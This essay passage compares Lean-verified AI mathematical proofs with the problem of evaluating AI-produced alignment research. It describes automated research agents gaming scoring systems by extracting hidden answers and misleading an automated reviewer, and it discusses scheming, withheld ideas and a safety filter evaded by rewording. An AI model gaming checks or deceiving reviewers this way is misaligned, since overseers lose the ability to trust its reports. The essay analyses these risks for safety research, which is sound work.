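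Con-leche's correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Trusting con-leche also means trusting the software that checked this proof and the ordinary hardware con-leche runs on. It is hard to see how a fault in any of these would happen to let through a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis in two quite different versions. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) announces a wager that, by September 2027, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to catch.

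### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Many AI-generated results come with both a written proof and a Lean proof, and readers may assume that the Lean proof confirms the written one. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was an early test of this assumption. OpenAI proved that an initially smooth flow can break down after a finite time, and published the result in both forms. Fortnow wrote about it the day after the announcement, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

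Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof confirms only the theorem. Their first example is a student's attempt to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The student writes p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. That proof shows that the theorem is true, but the student's argument is still wrong.

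This happens because the AI keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If a written step is false, the AI has to replace it to succeed, but the procedure doesn't require it to report the change.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an operation that reverses differentiation in a fixed direction. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, where k runs over pairs of whole numbers, and the Lean proof sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Both sums are finite, but the second requires one more derivative, so the Lean proof establishes a weaker estimate.

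The other difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of pressure by a quantity that depends on how large the difference between the solutions is in a region. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on how sharply that difference varies. The two proofs derive their bounds from different inequalities, and neither bound follows easily from the other.

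Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem OpenAI formalized to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other paper. In both cases GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in just over three minutes, although confirming it by hand took much longer. AI systems can therefore help people find such differences as well as introduce them.

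They also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if such an n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, with x and y natural numbers, there is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean will still accept an obvious translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. This sets r to 1 without any warning.

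By the theorem, no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether such an n exists. This holds even if the program has an oracle for the halting problem, which tells it whether any given program will eventually stop. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit. So no AI system can always either translate a text faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists.

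That theorem is about worst cases, and it applies to human translators too. A careful translator could often write "if such an n exists" or admit to being unsure, so the theorem doesn't show how often translations of real papers will go wrong. Meta's attempt in the spring of 2026 to formalize 26 textbooks provides better evidence. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through that book and could not find one accurate formalization. Meta had left most of the checking for faithfulness to other AI systems. The models have improved since, but this failure was in judging what a statement means, which the kernel cannot check.

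Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the Riemann proof could not differ from a written proof because there wasn't one. People have since written accounts based on the proof, and these may not match it.

### A readable proof that failed within hours

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil had meant to wait another year, and Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

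A public project then formalized the manuscript in Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents found 293 statements that were false as printed, about one every three pages. Many of these may be misprints, which are normal in a draft. A more serious finding was that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That step may well be true, but proving it would also prove the hypothesis.

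Masullo had said the manuscript was far from ready, so the episode was hardly a fair comparison of human and AI mathematics. It does show how quickly readers with AI tools can now examine a long written argument. Vakil's readers needed hours to find problems in 940 pages, while mathematicians had taken eleven years to notice the flaw in Kempe's short paper. The readers could also say where the argument failed, which would help Masullo or anyone else repair it.

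### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share. In their view, mathematicians value proofs because they give them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle go through the argument alone. They grant that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that such proofs are convincing partly because someone could turn them into formal ones. But they deny that a formal proof nobody understands is enough by itself.

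The Lean and Mathlib communities take the opposite view, at least in practice. They call Alpöge's code a proof and have full confidence in it. Two days after the announcement, Häggström (2026) also provisionally accepted the result in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, because experts had confirmed the Lean certificate. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers such a certificate the strongest check available but expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

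An advantage of the Lean proof is that people can check it without trusting any mathematician, though they still rely on software. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast computer can download the export and run con-leche in a few minutes. By contrast, the classification of finite simple groups was written in ordinary prose, and almost everyone who used it took it on trust.

De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about understanding. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, after the certification, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its methods to solve other problems, and no one can learn a method from a certificate. Philosophers had a similar argument about the four colour theorem, but readers of Appel and Haken's proof could at least follow its strategy.

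Thousands of published results assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and proving it removed that assumption whether or not anyone understood the proof. Even adapting the argument may take less understanding than De Toffoli and Duede suppose. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to the related functions for whole families of number fields, a result that depends on three published theorems being correct. At that point nobody had published a complete explanation of the original proof.

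### What people could explain by December

Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had understood them, and according to Torres he put the Riemann proof last. People started working to explain the proof immediately. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of all 175,187 files. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated RH atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into 14 components.

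In outline, the proof is fairly simple. It studies a sum over the primes up to x, adjusted to remove its average trend, and shows that over certain very long ranges of x this sum never rises much above √x. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the sum would swing by roughly x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰, that is about a hundred times √x, more than the bound allows. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line where the real part is ½. The zeros are symmetric about that line, so none lie to the left either.

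The hard part is proving the bound on the sum. Alpöge's argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which uses a polynomial that vanishes many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of about √x "theta lifts", constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Naskręcki's atlas shows that a kernel has separately checked the step from the bound to the hypothesis.

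Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide for readers trained in classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality of this kind, but derives that inequality from thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. He has since written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola, working with Claude, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a full exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem. By the end of the month, the accounts explained well how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the limit on the sum, but the only complete proof of that limit was still in the Lean code.

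## What the record implies for AI-produced alignment research

The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof within a day partly because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. Alignment research seldom has a statement that could be agreed on in this way. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether people would recognize good alignment research from an AI system.

### The dispute over evaluation

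In August 2022, OpenAI published a plan to train AI systems to do alignment research and gradually shift its own researchers from producing that research to reviewing it. OpenAI assumed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI, but acknowledged that this help could amplify subtle flaws in the AI assistant. That December, Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, defended the assumption that evaluation is easier. He argued that shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and that a reviewer can judge in hours a paper that took months to write.

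Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, had made a similar claim in June about research and development in virtually every field. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of alignment research, who thought that no AI output could be both safe for people to check and powerful enough to avert disaster. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system worth consulting knows more about the subject than its users do, so they can't foresee everything that would follow from its plan. He added that the field couldn't recognize real progress if it occurred, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

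John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued against the general principle that checking is easier than producing. The principle does have exceptions. For example, anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. One of Wentworth's practical examples was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm outside air into the house. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and leave good reviews. Christiano disputed how much cooling is lost, but Wentworth's wider point was that people who don't understand a problem don't know which flaws to look for.

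The two sides are partly answering different questions. Leike and Christiano compare the effort of checking research with the effort of producing it, whereas Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubt that the check will work. Nicholas Katz spent two months checking one chapter of a proof that had taken Wiles seven years, and he found the gap. The *BMJ*'s reviewers spent under two hours on each paper and missed about 70% of the planted errors. Checking took much less time than the research in both cases, but only Katz's check was reliable.

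The dispute is some evidence for the pessimists. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both worked on alignment for years and disagreed about which approaches were promising, so at least one of them must have been misjudging alignment research written by people.

### Sorting research by how people can evaluate it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that the answer depends on the kind of research. His goal is limited to an AI system that does alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could also build this system and then use it to help with the rest. People would therefore need to recognize research at the level of the best human work, which is easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

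Researchers already evaluate their colleagues' work, but they rely on more than the work itself. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because Bob could hardly have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. A researcher reading a colleague's paper can usually assume that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. That assumption is less safe for an AI system, which may have learned to flatter the reader's opinions or exploit a flaw in the scoring.

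Evidence about the process can come from easier problems. Suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a system on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result to predict how it will do on the third. Carlsmith warns that this method fails if the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals and behaves well to avoid detection.

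He then sorts research into three kinds. "Number-go-up" research, the easiest to evaluate, tries to improve a definite score, such as how rarely a model deceives people on a benchmark. "Normal science" requires more judgement, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was sound and how to interpret it, but later experiments can correct mistakes. He includes mathematics in this second kind because its methods of checking are strong. Much alignment research belongs here too. In one of his examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, since they can inspect any part of a model and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer.

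"Conceptual research" is the hardest kind to evaluate, because people can only do so by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. Within alignment, they include descriptions of possible threats, definitions of agency and overall safety strategies. Whether work falls in this category depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because it made testable predictions.

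He proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For example, a company could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties could recover them with the model's help. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. These are good experiments, but the studies of peer review suggest that people would find a larger share of planted errors than of natural ones.

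Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful, arguing that developers can ultimately measure AI capabilities by revenue, or by the production of chips and electricity, whereas measuring alignment always depends on fallible human judgement. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, in which case extra effort on automating alignment would not remove the difference.

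Bowkis and colleagues have a more specific objection. They consider a plan that begins with AI agents doing empirical work after people have confirmed that the agents are not scheming. They argue that these agents could still produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, because alignment includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent. This is a particular risk for Carlsmith's order of work, because the first successes would come in the research that is easiest to check.

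### Results from AI researchers in 2026

Anthropic's two main reports on the subject in 2026 both concern research problems whose solutions can be scored. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude scored 0.97 at training a strong model under a weak one's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the 800 hours of agent time cost about $18,000, and that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, which supports Leike's argument.

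They also report that none of them had predicted how the agents would cheat. One test involved judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On a programming test they simply ran the code. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, submit everything again and see whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

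A common safeguard is to test a method on data from a different source, but this failed on the mathematics and programming tests because the same shortcuts worked on the new data. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test such methods on entirely separate datasets. They did this for two methods developed on a third test, about people's preferences between chatbot replies. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other worked on mathematics but not programming. The method that later made no clear difference in Anthropic's production training had scored 0.78, so that result is not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

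The second report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, each with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed, as a percentage. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes neglecting any one benchmark. A method that scored 90%, 90% and 10% on three benchmarks would average 63%, but its geometric mean would be only 43%. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

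Chen and colleagues then checked the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and repeated the tests on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements mostly held. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to develop a method, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers attempted. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores was the best of about 150.

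In an early test of a more realistic case, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. Plans for automated alignment require weaker models to improve stronger ones' behaviour, as Sonnet did here, but the audit covered only the same ten failures.

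Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A benchmark can measure known failures, but a model that avoids all of them may still fail in a way nobody has thought to measure. In the version on Anthropic's alignment blog, Chen and colleagues leave "Reliably" out of the title and limit the claim to "Well-Characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better.

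### A proof about a safety filter

The nearest precedent for a formal safety result is a machine-checked proof. Suppose an AI system designs a filter that scores each request by taking a fixed weighted sum of numbers inside a language model, and blocks any request that scores above 0.5. The system also supplies a Lean proof that if none of the numbers changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If ε is 0.02 and the absolute values sum to 20, the score can fall by at most 0.4, so a request that scores 1.0 stays blocked.

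Lean could check this proof almost instantly, and nobody would need to trust its author. But a user who rewrites the request as a poem may change the numbers by much more than 0.02. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while the running model rounds its numbers. And the theorem doesn't show that dangerous requests score highly in the first place.

*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI-designed algorithms that come with written proofs of correctness. Several rounds of AI review caught many bugs, but could still leave gaps in a proof or subtle mismatches between the proof and the program. A Lean proof of the program itself would remove many of these, but the program's specification could still differ from what people want it to do.

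Experts could vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no agreed formal definition of "harmful request", and no one has mathematically described the set of things a user might type. Someone relying on the filter would have to test the theorem's assumptions by experiment, for example by measuring how much a rewording changes the numbers.

### An experiment on sycophancy

AI-run experiments most resemble the studies that the replication projects repeated. The sycophancy result in Chen and colleagues' report is a useful case because it was the weakest of the ten. Agents proposed 221 methods, and the best closed 26% of the gap. If every method had been worthless and chance moved scores by a standard deviation of two points, the best of 221 would still have scored between five and six points above zero on average. On those assumptions, luck can't explain a score of 26%.

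Smaller differences in the same report are much less reliable. Removing the forum where agents shared their findings lowered the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the initial literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive. The two starting scores differ by six points, so if both came from the complete system, chance could account for all of the forum's apparent benefit.

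Replication would settle this, and it would take little computing time. Each method trained for about half an hour on one processor, so retraining all 1,601 would take roughly 800 processor-hours, or eight hours on a hundred processors. The cancer project took nearly four years per paper on average. Every week, a company could repeat a random sample of its AI researchers' experiments with new random seeds and test questions, and publish the share that replicated.

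Repeating an experiment would still leave the benchmark unchecked. If a sycophancy benchmark mostly measures whether a model contradicts false statements in quizzes, every repetition may agree and still reveal little about how the model responds to a user with a bad business plan. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each run slow and expensive. Ding and colleagues' survey includes nine systems that run the whole research loop themselves. Seven of them rerun experiments mechanically without any outside check on the conclusions, and the only one with an external check inside the loop predates language-model agents.

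### An argument that a model will not scheme

The dispute over Mochizuki's work, which only a few experts could judge, is a closer precedent for conceptual arguments than the machine-checked proofs or the replication projects. Neither of those groups includes a good precedent.

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether its next model, which will do research unsupervised for weeks, is likely to scheme. The system replies with a long argument that the model is unlikely to scheme, because training rewards only short tasks and so will not give it long-term goals, without which it has no reason to scheme. Carlsmith thinks something like this is plausible for early AI systems that do research, because a system can do limited tasks for a project whose long-term goal belongs to other people. The opposing view is that any system capable of serious science must plan for the long term and will therefore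 scheme by default.

Experiments on current models would help only if the next model resembles them. Carlsmith points out that the opposing view makes the strong prediction that people will get no serious science from systems that are not scheming. But testing this requires knowing whether a system that does serious science is scheming, and a good schemer would look the same as an honest researcher. Progress in reading a model's internal reasoning could make it possible to tell them apart. Until then, two careful reviewers could study the argument for months and still disagree.

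The LANA team needed more than a year just to identify precisely where it was stuck in Mochizuki's proof. Unlike Mochizuki, an AI author could answer every reader's questions and rewrite the argument for each of them. This would help readers with unfamiliar vocabulary, but it would help less with a persuasive false premise, because the AI might explain the premise to each reader in the way that reader finds most convincing.

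Even a safety assessment built entirely from experiments has a conceptual part, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because somebody has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement of risk. As with the classification of finite simple groups, parts that are each sound may not fit together. For example, one AI system might show that a method reduces deception in conversations, and another might cite that result as evidence about agents that work alone for a week. Someone who checked each document separately could miss the error.

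### Better checkers and less trustworthy authors

In some respects, AI-produced alignment research should be easier to check than the historical cases suggest. The group theorists of 1980 had no AI agents to formalize their proof, and Kempe's readers had none to look for the flaw in his. Such agents can check a safety theorem, and they can compare a method's description with its code, as Anthropic's monitor did. A company also controls the whole record of its AI researchers' work, so it can keep every failed attempt. That would remove much of the selective publication that misled readers in psychology and medicine.

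In other respects the cases are too reassuring, because training on human approval selects for AI models whose mistakes human evaluators miss. Walter's faulty proof got past a referee who couldn't follow it, even though no such process had selected Walter.

Deliberate deception would be worse still. Carlsmith compares two managers who review an employee's work. One worries that the employee might make honest mistakes or be trying to get a good appraisal, while the other suspects that the employee wants the company to fail. The second manager needs much stricter standards, and Carlsmith notes that scientific review has rarely had to withstand such sabotage. A scheming system could also withhold its best ideas, and checking the papers it does submit would not recover them.

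The cheating that Chen and colleagues caught is only a hint of this. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for instance by planning to describe banned training data as something generic. The researchers say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

The harm from a late refutation also differs between fields. Early theorems that relied on the classification of finite simple groups held up because the list of groups turned out to be complete. In medicine, researchers put patients at risk when they began trials based on faulty genetic signatures. Carlsmith observes that developers can usually try again after a failed capabilities experiment, but may not get a second chance after a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous system.

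How much a slow refutation matters depends on how soon people act on the false result. Suppose refutations of false safety results arrive at random, after two years on average, and a company deploys a system three months after such a result is published. The chance that a refutation arrives before deployment is about 12%. If better tools reduced the average to two months, the chance would be about 78%. Waiting longer before deployment would have the same effect as faster checking, and it requires no new technology.

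### How much time there may be

In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of model capabilities had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

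The estimate depends on the analysis, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. They are in much the same position as mathematicians who knew that referees had accepted Mochizuki's papers but never saw the referees' reasons.

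METR's work also shows how long it can take to check a company's statement about safety. In August Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that research had more than doubled in speed, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The correction took about three months, which is very quick by historical standards, and required access that few outsiders have.

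Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which had not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or fourfold to ninefold. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggests an increase of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

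Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The underlying figures are uncertain, but even a constant doubled pace would leave less time for checking. In the four years that the cancer project spent on an average paper, AI research would then make nearly eight years of progress at the old rate. Wiles needed more than a year to repair a gap that he and Katz had already located.

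METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether AI has sped up the work of deciding what a safety benchmark should measure or whether an argument about scheming is sound. AI may be helping there too, but nobody has an index that would show it. If it isn't, the people who have to judge such arguments now have about six months before the systems they are judging progress as much as they previously would have in a year.
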